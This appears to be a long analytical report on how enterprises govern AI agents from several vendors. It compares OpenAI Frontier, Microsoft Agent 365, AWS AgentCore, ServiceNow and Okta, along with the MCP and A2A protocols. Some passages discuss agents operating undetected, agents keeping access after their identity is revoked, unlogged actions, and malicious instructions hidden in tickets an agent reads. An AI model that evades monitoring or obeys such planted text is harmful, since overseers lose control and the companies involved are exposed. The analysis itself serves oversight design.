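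In August 2026 Salesforce (2026) also announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that lets salespeople read and update Salesforce records from inside Claude. It was for pilot customers at launch, according to PPC Land. It relies on AIforce, which Salesforce says opens a customer's data and workflows to "any agent" through MCP servers and other programming interfaces. Claude's actions still pass through Salesforce, so the 20% discount rule would apply to them. This answers much of the last-mile objection to outside agents, since an agent that acts through Salesforce doesn't need its own copy of the rules.

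On 2 December 2026 OpenAI joined a similar arrangement. Salesforce (2026) announced that ChatGPT now connects to Salesforce through a new MCP server, and that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can watch accounts and update meeting notes. Benioff said that the work follows customers' "rules and permissions" on Salesforce's infrastructure. OpenAI has thus accepted that Salesforce manages the rules for at least some agents, while selling Frontier as the layer that governs all of them.

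Microsoft's Copilot has supported MCP since at least December 2025. Moore (2026) reports in *Salesforce and Microsoft team up for 'Copilotforce'* that the two companies announced a partnership called Copilotforce in November 2026 to apply AI to companies' customer data. Salesforce also planned to make its agent, Coworker, generally available in Microsoft Teams that month, which would let employees use it without leaving Microsoft's software.

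Claude Cowork is more closed on models, because Anthropic sells it as a way to use Claude, but it is open to outside connections. At launch it could link to Microsoft 365, Box, Asana and HubSpot. The January plugins are open source, so a law firm can rewrite the legal plugin to match its own contracts. Claude can also hand work to an outside agent. *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (The Letter Two, 2026) describes an integration, announced in January 2026, in which Claude calls Agentforce to do part of the reasoning.

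Claude Code is closed source, unlike Codex, but it can run models other than Claude. Liu and Han ran Chinese models in it through a compatibility layer, and *Beyond Final Scores* used it as the common harness for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. Using other models this way takes some technical work, and a business would want to know whether Anthropic supports it before relying on it.

OpenAI's contrast between Frontier and closed stacks is therefore weak on access to data. It was already weak when Frontier launched, because Salesforce (2025) had announced in October 2025 that companies would be able to use Agentforce from ChatGPT. Agentforce's position on choice of models is clearer than Frontier's was at launch. Each company tends to open the parts it doesn't depend on for income. Salesforce accepts rival models but keeps the customer records and rules, while Anthropic publishes its plugins but keeps Cowork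 on Claude.

The contrast is stronger on management. Salesforce can enforce its rules on any agent that acts through its software, but not on what agents do elsewhere. Anthropic launched Cowork as an agent for getting work done, not as a manager of other vendors' agents. OpenAI promised a single set of identities, permissions and evaluations for a company's agents wherever they work, which is more than an embedded agent provides. Microsoft makes a similar promise with Agent 365, so even on management, Frontier differs more from Copilot's agents than from Microsoft's whole range.

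## The case for a manager that does not sell the agents

OpenAI and several of its critics agree that large companies will use agents from many vendors and need one layer to manage them. But the critics think a company that competes to supply agents should not also decide what each agent may do and judge how well it performs. Most of those who argued this after Frontier's launch had products of their own to sell. Okta sells identity software, which controls who can log in to a company's applications, and Tatyana Mamut runs Wayfound, whose software monitors agents. Both companies would gain if buyers did not use OpenAI to manage their agents. Constellation Research, which sells research and advice on business technology, has less at stake.

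Besides the conflict of interest, the critics worry about agents that a manager never detects and about long commitments while models are changing quickly. Only the conflict of interest depends directly on who owns the management layer.

### Ranking a competitor's agent

Soon after the launch, Okta published a response saying that relying on a model provider "to also serve as the primary security auditor" can weaken oversight. It wanted a clear boundary between the company that develops agents and the one that controls their access. Okta's objection was about security, but it applies at least as well to judging agents' work, where OpenAI has more to gain.

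In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs two support agents on Frontier, one from OpenAI and one from Sierra. Out of 1,000 complaints, OpenAI's agent passes 180 to human staff and issues ten wrong refunds, while Sierra's passes on 240 and issues two. If each complaint that reaches the staff costs $5, Sierra's agent is cheaper overall when a wrong refund costs more than $37.50. A dashboard that ranks agents by the share of complaints they settle alone would still put OpenAI's first, so the choice of measure would bias the ranking even though every figure was accurate.

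Scoring by AI could also favor OpenAI's agents. *Management for Agents* inferred from OpenAI's promotional pictures that customers might be able to have a language model score qualities such as politeness. If that model came from OpenAI, it might give higher scores to OpenAI's agent than to a competitor's because the agent's answers resembled its own writing. Routing, the choice of which agent gets each case, could matter even more. If Frontier came to make that choice, a default that sent unclear cases to OpenAI's agent would bring OpenAI paid work, and few customers would notice.

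Customers have some protection because they can choose their own measures and check a sample of cases by hand, and because OpenAI would lose partners if one of them caught it cheating. Okta's product would not help much with this problem. Identity software can stop an agent from opening the payroll file, but it can't check whether the agent answered a complaint correctly. A product like Wayfound's fits the argument better, because an outside observer can score two agents without having built either.

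### Agents that nobody registered

Okta also warned that "shadow agents" built outside OpenAI's ecosystem could operate undetected. Microsoft (2026) described how these agents appear when employees install programs such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The programs can then change code or read confidential files without the IT department knowing. Frontier would probably miss an agent that nobody had built in it or imported into it.

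To find hidden agents, even an independent manager needs access to the places where they run, and the companies with the most access are often large vendors with agents of their own. In May 2026, Microsoft's early-access customers could see which Windows devices ran OpenClaw and block common ways of running it, and Microsoft planned to add Claude Code soon. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling IT requests and other internal work, was searching 30 outside systems for agents that month, including AWS, SAP and Workday, according to The Letter Two (2026). *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the company had more than 400 connectors for finding agents by October.

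An identity provider detects an agent when the agent requests access from it. It can miss an agent that uses a password or key that a programmer pasted into a script, a practice Okta lists as a risk. Okta has found a real gap in Frontier here, but Microsoft is probably better placed than Okta to fill it on Windows computers.

### Long commitments

Mamut told VentureBeat that "nobody is signing multi-year contracts anymore", because a company needs to be able to switch if something better comes out the next month. She also said that everyone she talks to expects to settle on a single all-purpose system eventually. Her argument is therefore stronger against committing to Frontier in February 2026 than against ever committing to it.

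With a separate manager, a firm that replaces an OpenAI agent with one that runs on Claude can keep its permissions, logs and test results where they are. VentureBeat counted the choice of models as an advantage for AWS, whose customers can build an agent that picks the best model for each task.

But a firm can also become dependent on a neutral manager. After it has entered a thousand permissions in ServiceNow, leaving ServiceNow will be slow too. Constellation Research thought Frontier might gain customers because some companies want to avoid depending on the vendors of their business applications. A buyer worried about dependence could therefore either avoid OpenAI or choose it, according to which supplier it already feels stuck with.

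### The alternatives in late 2026

Constellation Research wrote in its note on the launch that the largest cloud companies "simply look more neutral" than OpenAI, and put ServiceNow in the same group. It didn't explain why. One likely reason is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can charge customers for computing no matter whose model they run.

The cloud companies' products have much in common. Microsoft Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, and by 17 November customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026). Amazon Bedrock AgentCore has been generally available since October 2025. The AWS documentation describes a registry of agents and tools, and a gateway that can check every tool request before it goes through. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* lists a registry, a gateway and a unique identity for each agent. All three features were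 generally available by 30 July 2026, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026).

ServiceNow's product is AI Control Tower, which the consultancy Cyntexa says is now called Super Intelligence Control Tower. An independent identity provider such as Okta offers a narrower service. The table compares all five, using Okta's response from early 2026 for the last row.

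| Manager | What it manages | Whose models agents can use | What its owner also sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Inventory, identity, access and monitoring for Microsoft's agents, partners' agents and some agents on employees' computers; identities for agents from 11 outside platforms in preview | Those of any connected platform, including Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's | Copilot agents, office software and cloud computing |
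| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Runtime, identity, monitoring and tool access; a registry that also lists agents on other clouds or a customer's own machines | Any, whether or not Amazon's Bedrock service offers them | Its own and other companies' models, and cloud computing |
| Google Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Runtime, registry, identity, evaluation and monitoring; a gateway that extends Google's policies to some systems outside its cloud | More than 200, including Gemini, Claude and Llama | Gemini models and agents, and cloud computing |
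| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | Discovery, permissions, monitoring and costs for ServiceNow's agents and third-party agents | A choice of makers for ServiceNow's own agents; outside agents keep theirs | Agents and workflow software |
| Okta | Agents' identities and access, but not the quality of their work | Any; Okta names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot | Identity software for people |

All four large vendors are at least as clear about accepting other companies' models as OpenAI was at Frontier's launch. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) also says AgentCore works with agents written using OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's equivalent. ServiceNow's *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Zurich* describe the choice of model makers for ServiceNow's own agents.

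They differ more in how closely they can control an outside agent, and ServiceNow showed the closest control. In October 2026 it announced AI Passport, a signed digital credential that specifies what an agent may do, which systems it may use and who is responsible for it. In a demonstration that Gillin described, ServiceNow gave a third-party support agent permission to issue refunds below $25. The agent paid an $18 refund by itself, but the system blocked a $40 one while the agent was working. An administrator can also pause an agent, restrict it to certain tools or shut it off. ServiceNow said that AI Passport uses open specifications, so other identity providers can issue and check the credentials.

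Management can also mean much less than this. Microsoft's instructions for an earlier preview of Agent 365 covered agents on four outside platforms. For Google's platform, Microsoft asked for permission to list agents, read their details and delete them. An administrator with only those powers can see that an agent exists and remove it, but can't cap its refunds at $25.

Microsoft has since gone further. In November it was rolling out identities in its own access system for agents from 11 outside platforms, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce, and it expected to finish in December. These identities let administrators apply supported access rules to the agents and withdraw their access. The feature was still in preview, and Microsoft wrote that capabilities vary by platform. Techzine, a technology news site, had heard from many vendors that managing agents on other companies'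 platforms is very hard because no standard exists for it. If so, a manager from a company that doesn't sell agents would face the same difficulty.

### How OpenAI could reply

OpenAI could respond by pointing to the last column of the table. Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow all sell agents, and Amazon and Google make models. Microsoft also held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If companies that sell agents shouldn't manage them, that rules out most of the companies Constellation called neutral-looking, as well as OpenAI.

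ServiceNow presents itself as a manager of everyone's AI, but SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow bids to become the control tower for enterprise AI* (2026) reported that it was also expanding an "Autonomous Workforce" of its own agents. It also buys from the companies whose agents it would manage. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic and Google among the suppliers of models for its software, and on 28 October 2026 OpenAI announced that more OpenAI models and agents would go into ServiceNow's products.

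The same day, ServiceNow formed the Control Tower Alliance with 11 founding members, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Okta. Kong (2026), which makes software that connects applications, confirmed that it had also joined. *ServiceNow's AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026), from Frontier Research, reports that ServiceNow plans to test and certify partners' products before offering them to customers, but warns that membership doesn't prove that any integration works. The plan also gives ServiceNow the conflict of interest that critics see in OpenAI, because it will certify companies whose agents compete with its own. But OpenAI's membership weakens any claim that only OpenAI can manage its agents.

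Okta and Wayfound escape most of this criticism, but each does only part of the job. A firm that wanted a fully independent management layer might need one product to control access, another to score agents' work and a third to find unregistered agents. Someone would have to connect each product to Frontier, Agentforce and everywhere else the firm's agents run. OpenAI could fairly say that this recreates the fragmentation Frontier is supposed to end.

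Even two broad managers can cover the same agents. Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow was extending its control tower to agents in Microsoft Agent 365. By November, Microsoft was including ServiceNow among the platforms whose agents receive Microsoft identities. A customer of both could have the same agent in two registries, and would have to decide which registry prevails if an administrator pauses the agent in only one.

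A separate manager also costs money. Microsoft's launch price for Agent 365 was $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. A company with 2,000 such people would pay $360,000 a year at that price, unless it already had the larger Microsoft package that includes the product.

The maker of an agent can also fix the problems it finds. *Management for Agents* described Agent 365 as more focused on security and governance, and Frontier as offering more for building, evaluating and improving agents. An outside manager that finds an agent issuing wrong refunds can pause it, but usually has to ask the maker for a fix. OpenAI can do both for its own agents but not for Sierra's, so this argument supports using Frontier to manage OpenAI's agents more than to manage everyone's.

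### Has a manager favoured its own agents?

No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google or ServiceNow has ranked its own agents too highly or sent them work that a competitor's agent should have had. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a customer sees only its own agents' records and a vendor has little reason to publish a comparison in which its agent loses.

Managers connect to some agents more easily and deeply than to others. According to Microsoft's documentation, agents built in Foundry, the company's own development platform, appear in Agent 365 "without manual registration". For an outside platform, an administrator has to set up a connection and grant access. This gives Microsoft's agents an advantage with a busy IT department.

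The inequality has an innocent explanation, which is that Microsoft controls both ends of the connection to Foundry but only one end of the connection to Google. Some types of Foundry agent also lack full support in Agent 365, which would be odd if Microsoft were withholding features to hurt competitors.

A large customer could fairly test the manager's evaluations by giving two vendors' agents the same cases, hiding which agent produced which answer, and comparing the manager's scores with those of independent graders. It could test routing by comparing the manager's choices with each agent's record on similar cases. The customer could run both tests on its own data if it could export the full records from the manager.

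## Can outside agents really be managed on Frontier?

OpenAI has promised that Frontier will manage outside agents' permissions, give them shared context and evaluate them, as well as list and delete them. Some of these jobs are far harder than others when another company wrote the agent, so a buyer has to check each one separately.

### What OpenAI promised and what reporters could confirm

The strongest evidence of openness at the launch was OpenAI's diagram of Frontier, which put third-party agents on the same layers as OpenAI's own. OpenAI was more cautious in the text. It mentioned agents "integrated from other vendors you already use" while explaining where employees can reach agents, such as in ChatGPT or an existing business application. An employee could open a vendor's agent from ChatGPT without Frontier having any control over it.

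Reporters learned little more. VentureBeat found OpenAI unclear about other vendors' models and said the company did not specify whether customers could bring the third-party tools they already used. TechTarget could get no product details about the promised security and governance controls, or about the open standards beyond support for MCP.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Frontier was partly a service at that point. Given time, an engineer with access to both systems can connect almost any agent to almost anything. OpenAI could therefore promise support for third-party agents in good faith without having built a feature for them. But such a connection depends on the engineer and on the vendor's cooperation, and one customer's success wouldn't make it easier for the next customer to do the same alone.

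Nine months later, OpenAI's public description was no more specific. On 19 November 2026 the product page still had the diagram with third-party agents, but OpenAI named no protocol for connecting them and no outside agent that had been connected. Customers may have fuller instructions, since they deal directly with OpenAI's sales staff and engineers. Everyone else has to rely on the company's general statements and the documentation for its other products.

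### Seven steps, from listing an agent to choosing its model

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Documented" means anyone can read how to do the step. "Stated" means OpenAI has said or clearly implied that Frontier does it, but has not published how.

| Step | Agent the customer built | Third-party agent |
|---|---|---|
| List it | Stated | Stated, in the diagram |
| Give it an identity | Stated | Stated by implication |
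| Log its actions | Stated | Unknown for work on the vendor's servers |
| Let it read business context | Stated | Stated, for vendors that build for Frontier |
| Run it in Frontier's runtime | Stated; documented only for OpenAI's separate Agents API | Unknown |
| Evaluate and improve it | Stated | Evaluation stated, in the diagram; improvement unknown |
| Let it use a non-OpenAI model | Possible in the Agents SDK; unknown in Frontier | Unknown whether Frontier sets any limit |

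A hypothetical example shows why the right-hand column is weaker. A travel company buys a third-party agent, which runs on the vendor's servers, to rebook customers when an airline cancels a flight. The agent reads the booking, checks the company's rules, asks airlines for seats, messages the traveller and charges any difference in fare.

Listing this agent is easy, but keeping the entry accurate is harder because the vendor can change the agent at any time. *Management for Agents* reported that administrators could import agents, but importing could mean either copying an agent's instructions and tools into Frontier or just linking to an agent that stays where it is. The travel company could copy an agent that its own programmers wrote, but it could probably only link to the rebooking agent, because few vendors would hand over the instructions they sell.

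OpenAI wrote that each "AI coworker", its name for an agent in Frontier, has its own identity and permissions. Elsewhere in the same post, it used that name for agents from other vendors too, so the promise seems to include them. But a Frontier identity restricts an agent only in systems that check it. If the travel company gave the vendor a password to the booking system two years ago, the agent can keep using that password after an administrator cancels its Frontier identity.

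Logs have a similar gap. OpenAI promises monitoring and detailed logs "across the Frontier platform", but much of the rebooking agent's work happens elsewhere. If one rebooking takes nine actions and three of them request company data through Frontier, Frontier can record those three. The other six, which might include the charge to the customer's card, appear in Frontier only if the vendor sends its own records. An agent that the travel company wrote itself is easier to follow. According to daily.dev's *OpenAI upgrades its Agents SDK with sandboxing and a new model harness*, the SDK's harness includes tracing, which records an agent's steps.

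OpenAI made its clearest offer to other vendors on business context. Because Frontier uses open standards, OpenAI wrote, "software teams can plug in and build agents" that share the same context. Inviting vendors to build for Frontier is a smaller promise than accepting the agents they already sell. Still, a third-party agent has the best chance at this step, since MCP already covers access to data. Frontier could offer its business context through an MCP server, and the rebooking agent could read from it like any other source.

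The closest service to the runtime that has public instructions is the Agents API, where OpenAI hosts the harness. Its documentation, *Agents API*, defines an agent as a model, instructions, tools and MCP servers, so a finished agent with its own harness doesn't fit. The travel company's programmers could move one of their agents there by copying its instructions and reconnecting its tools, but this would change the harness, and they would have to test the agent again. The rebooking vendor could do the same, but would then have two versions of its product to maintain.

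Frontier can partly evaluate an outside agent. If it received the rebooking agent's results, it could compare them with what travellers wanted. But OpenAI has not explained how its promised feedback would reach an agent that runs on another company's servers.

Customers can at least use other companies' models in OpenAI's code library, the Agents SDK. In April 2026 the SDK still supported more than 100 models, according to daily.dev, and OpenAI had told TechTarget that Frontier would bundle it. A programmer could therefore use part of the Frontier package to write an agent that runs on Claude. It remains unclear whether Frontier would host and evaluate that agent as it does one that runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which announced the new harness, described it as "built correctly for OpenAI models", so other models may work less well in it.

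### Why MCP is not enough

In an MCP exchange, a server sends the agent's software a list of the tools it offers and the inputs each one requires, then carries out the requests it receives. The protocol covers the tools in much more detail than the agent using them.

The rebooking agent could use MCP with Frontier in two ways. It could request company data from a server that Frontier runs. Frontier could refuse a request, but it would receive no information about what the agent did between requests. Or the vendor could present its whole agent as a single tool called "rebook traveller", which an OpenAI agent could call to get an answer, such as a new flight number. Frontier would record the request and the answer, but it would have no record that the agent had charged the traveller $400 for a $40 difference unless the vendor reported it.

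Rao Surapaneni, a Google Cloud vice president, told The Information that MCP "works great" for a developer or department with full access to the data and tools. When agents have to work across those boundaries, Google uses a different protocol, which it created. Surapaneni therefore has an interest in that protocol, but people without a product to sell have described the same need. *AI Protocols* (2025), a working draft submitted to the IETF, which develops many internet standards, explains that an agent may receive a request it isn't suited to and have to pass it to another. It treats communication between agents as a possible area for further standards.

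### What A2A adds

In Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file at a predictable web address that describes the agent's skills and how to contact it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent opens a task, reports whether it is working, has failed or has refused, and returns the result. The sender can cancel a running task. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that version 1.0, the first stable version, added signed cards, which let software check cryptographically whose agent it has found.

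With A2A, Frontier could find the rebooking agent, verify its card, assign it a cancelled flight and stop the task if it took too long. That would put the listing step on a public standard and cover some of the identity and logging steps. Frontier still couldn't watch the agent work. The Linux Foundation presents agents' ability to coordinate "without sharing internal memory" as an advantage. It does protect vendors' methods and their other customers' data, but it also means a supervisor can't see the nine actions behind a rebooking unless the vendor reports them.

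A management layer would also have to add a good deal to A2A. The protocol provides for cancelling a task and reporting that it is complete, but not for forbidding an agent to charge more than $50 or checking that it did the task well. In April 2026 the project still planned to bring together separate efforts on a registry, the shared list in which a company would look up its agents.

OpenAI adopted MCP early. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's support puts MCP in pole position as agentic AI standard* reports that OpenAI added it to the Agents SDK and planned to add it to its API and the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI has supported A2A much less. When the Linux Foundation marked the protocol's first year in April 2026, it named eight supporters, including AWS, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, but not OpenAI. That omission is weak evidence on its own, because A2A had more than 150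 supporters. But by then Microsoft had built A2A into Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and AWS had built it into AgentCore's runtime. OpenAI has announced nothing comparable for Frontier.

In June 2026, the Agents SDK still lacked A2A support. Oxygen56 (2026), an outside programmer, proposed an optional extension to add it in *feat*, a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub. The extension would let an OpenAI agent call any A2A agent as a tool, and let other vendors' agents call the OpenAI agent. OpenAI's automated code reviewer found that when the other agent refused a task, the extension returned the refusal as a normal result. A dashboard relying on that code might have counted a refused rebooking as a completed one. Oxygen56 fixed the problems the reviewer had found and resubmitted the proposal the next day. The work suggests that OpenAI could readily add A2A support to the SDK,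 and since the SDK is open source, a determined customer could write the extension itself.

OpenAI moved somewhat closer to A2A in August, with no visible change to its products. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the protocol was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. OpenAI and more than 250 other members now back the organisation that hosts A2A, but membership doesn't oblige them to use the protocol. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies "want the whole stack to be open" and that a single open protocol is not enough for them.

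### What OpenAI shipped after the launch

OpenAI released several agent products in 2026 that could have made Frontier's general promise specific enough for customers to check, but most of them made OpenAI's own agents easier to build and reach.

Workspace agents, which are agents in ChatGPT that other software can trigger, are one example. The developer site that carries OpenAI's *Agents*, a guide to its tools for programmers, also covers them. The travel company's booking system could start one whenever an airline cancels a flight. This lets outside software use an agent on OpenAI's platform, but to manage the rebooking vendor's agent, Frontier would have to connect to an agent elsewhere.

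In July OpenAI introduced Presence, which *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build* (Hale, 2026) describes as an attempt to integrate AI agents better. Integration was a large part of Frontier's original appeal. A product like this extends that appeal only if it supports other vendors' agents, since connecting OpenAI's agents to more of a company's software does little for openness.

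The following month, OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* announced a plugin that lets administrators check usage, change permissions and adjust limits by asking in a conversation. These are some of the jobs Frontier is supposed to do for every agent. Customers could download this plugin and try it, but OpenAI offered it for ChatGPT Work and Codex, two of its own products.

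The Agents API, which entered public beta on 10 September, was more open about where agents work. Nine partners that OpenAI named, including Cloudflare, Oracle and Vercel, can supply the *sandbox*, an isolated space for running code and handling files. OpenAI says a developer's application controls the computing only if the developer hosts the sandbox. Even then, the service has no option for OpenAI to retain none of a customer's data, and it offers data residency only in the United States. A bank that must keep customer records in Europe might be unable to use it.

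The API therefore gives customers more choice over where the work runs than over which agent does it. Outside tools can connect through MCP, and an outside agent could take part if its maker presented it as a tool, though some detail would be lost. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Frontier, so it isn't clear whether an agent on the Agents API automatically appears in Frontier's logs or evaluations. If it does, Frontier has gained a convenient way to run new agents that customers build on OpenAI's harness, but that still wouldn't help a customer with forty agents from other suppliers.

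At DevDay, its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI said ChatGPT's new role as a "shared surface" was part of its commitment to an open ecosystem. One element was plugin extensions, which let outside developers put a complete application inside ChatGPT. The rebooking vendor could presumably build one powered by its own agent, which an employee could then use without leaving ChatGPT. This would fulfil what the launch post said about reaching agents through any interface, but it would give the travel company no new control over what the agent charges.

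OpenAI also announced a Marketplace at the conference. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, explains that eligible companies can use part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI to buy approved software from its partners. 赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese guide to the announcements, counts 32 partners. A company that has committed $10 million to OpenAI could spend some of it on another vendor's product, which makes the purchase easier to approve. But buying an agent through OpenAI doesn't bring the agent under OpenAI's supervision.

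The main attraction was dots, always-on agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and can use more than 4,000 applications. They offer the kind of access to outside software that someone needs from an assistant that reads email and updates a calendar. In his tests, Shipper often had trouble with permissions and lost messages, and he and his dot both mixed up which computer it should use. He was testing a new product for individuals, and he expected OpenAI to fix many of the faults within a week or two. But if permissions can go wrong when OpenAI makes the model, the harness and the application, an agent with parts from several companies will need careful testing.

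These releases widened what outside developers can connect to OpenAI's products and where OpenAI's agents can work, but none of them publicly settled how Frontier gives a third-party agent an identity, follows its work or improves it. OpenAI kept third-party agents in the diagram, so it didn't formally narrow the promise. The releases may still narrow it in practice, because a customer that wants to start quickly now has several well-documented ways to build on OpenAI's harness but no public guide to bringing in a competitor's agent.

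### Rival agents in use

By early December 2026, no named customer had publicly described running a rival's agent under Frontier. In the launch post, State Farm's Joe Park said that Frontier would help "thousands of State Farm agents", but he meant the people who sell its insurance. On the product page, OpenAI described a communications company's call centres and a bank's back office that handles hundreds of millions of events a year, but it didn't name either customer or the makers of the agents involved. The Frontier Partners are the most likely source of third-party agents on the platform, but their agents may run on OpenAI's models.

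At the launch, Torsten Volk of the research firm Omdia told TechTarget that he liked the idea of Frontier being able to "catch and tame wild agents" made with tools such as OpenClaw and Claude Cowork. The closest thing to a public example is OpenAI's own system for securing "persistent agents like OpenClaw" internally, which it described in a post on 12 November. The system combines central control services with agent identities, monitoring, automatic review and the sandbox technology from Codex.

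This method could work without the agent maker's help because OpenAI controls the machines the agent runs on. It can block a connection or stop the program whatever the agent's instructions are. The travel company could do much the same with an agent on its own laptops, but not with one on the rebooking vendor's servers. OpenAI's experience with OpenClaw is therefore encouraging for agents that a customer runs itself, but it offers little evidence about agents that a competitor hosts.

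The lack of examples most likely means that rival agents under Frontier are rare, or that the customers who have them are still running small trials. Large companies often keep their choice of suppliers confidential, and OpenAI started Frontier with only a few customers, which could also explain the lack. But OpenAI has had ten months and a strong commercial reason to show a Claude or Gemini agent working under Frontier's permissions, since a working example would answer its critics better than a diagram. Microsoft, by comparison, publishes a count of the agents registered in Agent 365 and says the product covers agents from other companies, although the count doesn't show how many are Microsoft's own.

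OpenAI has been more specific about putting its own agents under a competitor's management. In September it announced specialist dots, agents that a company sets up centrally for jobs such as accounting, marketing or legal work. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement, has a section on introducing them into Microsoft Agent 365. According to 新浪财经's *OpenAI ：正与微软合作，将专业版 Dots 智能体接入* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, OpenAI was working with Microsoft to bring them under Microsoft's governance and security controls. OpenAI has given no such details about managing a Microsoft agent on Frontier.

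## Who controls access to business systems?

OpenAI's customers keep their sales records, accounts and messages mostly in software made by other companies. Salesforce, SAP and Slack each decide which outside programs can connect, what those programs can do and how much data they can take. A customer can give an agent permission to use its records, but the agent can do little with that permission if the software's owner provides no way to connect.

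### Connections OpenAI has named

At launch, OpenAI promised to connect Frontier to data warehouses, customer-relationship software, ticketing tools and internal applications, but it didn't name any products in these categories in its launch post. It has since announced or documented many connections by name, but they are for ChatGPT, Codex and dots rather than Frontier. These are the main ones as of early December 2026.

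| Connection | Date | OpenAI product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories of business system | 5 February 2026 | Frontier | Offered to a limited set of customers; no products named |
| ServiceNow | 28 October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | Announced |
| More than 20 healthcare plugins | 16 November 2026 | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Launched |
| More than 30 new or expanded sales plugins | 17 November 2026 | ChatGPT | Launched |
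| Salesforce, expanded plugin | 2 December 2026 | ChatGPT and dots | Beta |
| Epic, software for patient records | Undated help page | ChatGPT and Codex | Documented, read-only |

The counts are a rough guide at best. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Sales* reports 30 plugins, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* (2026) counts the more than 20 applications behind them, including Salesforce and HubSpot. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, lists 21 healthcare plugins, but a few have names like "Notable Integration Specs" and "Oracle HDI Overview", which sound more like technical documentation than tools for opening patient records.

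OpenAI's agreement with ServiceNow began in January 2026, shortly before Frontier's launch. In October OpenAI wrote that a new integration "will bring business context and workflow actions directly into ChatGPT". Frontier also has a layer called business context, but OpenAI was describing a connection to ChatGPT.

The Salesforce agreement is older and more detailed. In October 2025, Salesforce made OpenAI's models a preferred option for Agentforce customers and said OpenAI had chosen Slack as the first business platform for a third-party ChatGPT app. The December 2026 plugin does much more, and OpenAI lists 60 skills for it, from planning an account to managing approvals. Salesforce wrote in a press release that ChatGPT can draw up a quote from live prices and send it for approval. In a testimonial in the same release, the consulting firm West Monroe, a customer, said automated weekly reports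 save it more than 13,000 hours a year. Frontier Research's *Salesforce and OpenAI Bring Governed CRM Workflows to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that neither company has published measured results from large deployments.

Snowflake, which sells data warehouses, would be an obvious source of business context for Frontier. In April 2026, Dresser named it among the companies that help customers integrate OpenAI's technology, but that is much less specific than documentation of a Frontier connector would be.

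OpenAI has described its main agreements with software owners as work on ChatGPT and its other products, and hasn't publicly tied them to Frontier. Frontier customers might still benefit from these agreements, since OpenAI planned to bundle ChatGPT Enterprise into the platform. How much they benefit depends on whose account the agent uses.

### One request through an MCP connection

Suppose a hotel chain keeps its repair tickets in software whose vendor runs an MCP server. The manager of the Leeds and York hotels asks an agent whether anyone has reported the broken lift in Leeds.

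The agent's software contacts the server. The server refuses the request because it doesn't prove who is asking, and directs the software to a login page. The manager signs in with her usual account and approves the connection. The login service then issues a token, a temporary digital pass, so the agent never handles her password. The token's *scope* lists the kinds of action it allows, which the chain's administrator has limited to reading tickets and adding comments.

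With the token, the agent's software can request a list of available tools. The server returns three, for searching tickets, reading a ticket and adding a comment, and describes the inputs each one needs. The vendor decides which tools to list, so if it hasn't built one for closing tickets, nobody can add it by changing a setting in Frontier.

The model picks the search tool and fills in the word "lift". The server checks the token's scope and the manager's own permissions before returning any results. Five open tickets across the chain mention a lift, but her account covers only Leeds and York, so the server returns two. The model reads them and tells her that a guest reported the Leeds lift on Tuesday and an engineer is coming on Friday. The text of both tickets has now left the vendor's software, along with any malicious instructions hidden in it. The vendor then has to rely mainly on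 its contract to control what happens to the text.

The ticketing software logs a search under the manager's account. OpenAI's software should log her question, the tool the model chose and the answer it gave. Someone investigating a mistake would want both logs, the first to see which tickets left the system and the second to see why the agent asked for them.

The Epic connection has a similar sign-in, although OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether it uses MCP. According to OpenAI, a hospital's administrator enters the address of its Epic system, sets up the login service and turns on the app. Each employee then signs in with a personal Epic account. ChatGPT can read the charts the employee is already allowed to read, but can't change them.

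This arrangement suits a nurse who asks ChatGPT a question, but it suits Frontier less well because OpenAI promised that each Frontier agent would have its own identity. When an agent checks repair tickets at three in the morning, no manager is there to sign in. The agent could reuse a manager's token, but the vendor's log would then attribute the agent's actions to the manager. Or the agent could have its own account in the ticketing software, if the vendor permits that, though the vendor might charge for it as it would for another employee. A working ChatGPT plugin therefore doesn't show that a Frontier agent can use the same system unattended.

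Many older business systems have no MCP server, but they often have an *API*, a set of commands through which one program can use another. Salesforce sells MuleSoft MCP Bridge, which turns a customer's existing APIs into tools for ChatGPT and other agents. The customer's IT department chooses which systems agents can reach through it and what they can do there. A company owns its internal applications, so it can open them to Frontier without asking any vendor.

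### Seventy-two links or eighteen adapters

If a company has 12 agents and 6 business systems, and every agent uses every system, MCP would replace 12 × 6 = 72 separate links with 12 + 6 = 18 adapters. Adding a seventh system would require 12 more links without MCP but only one more adapter with it.

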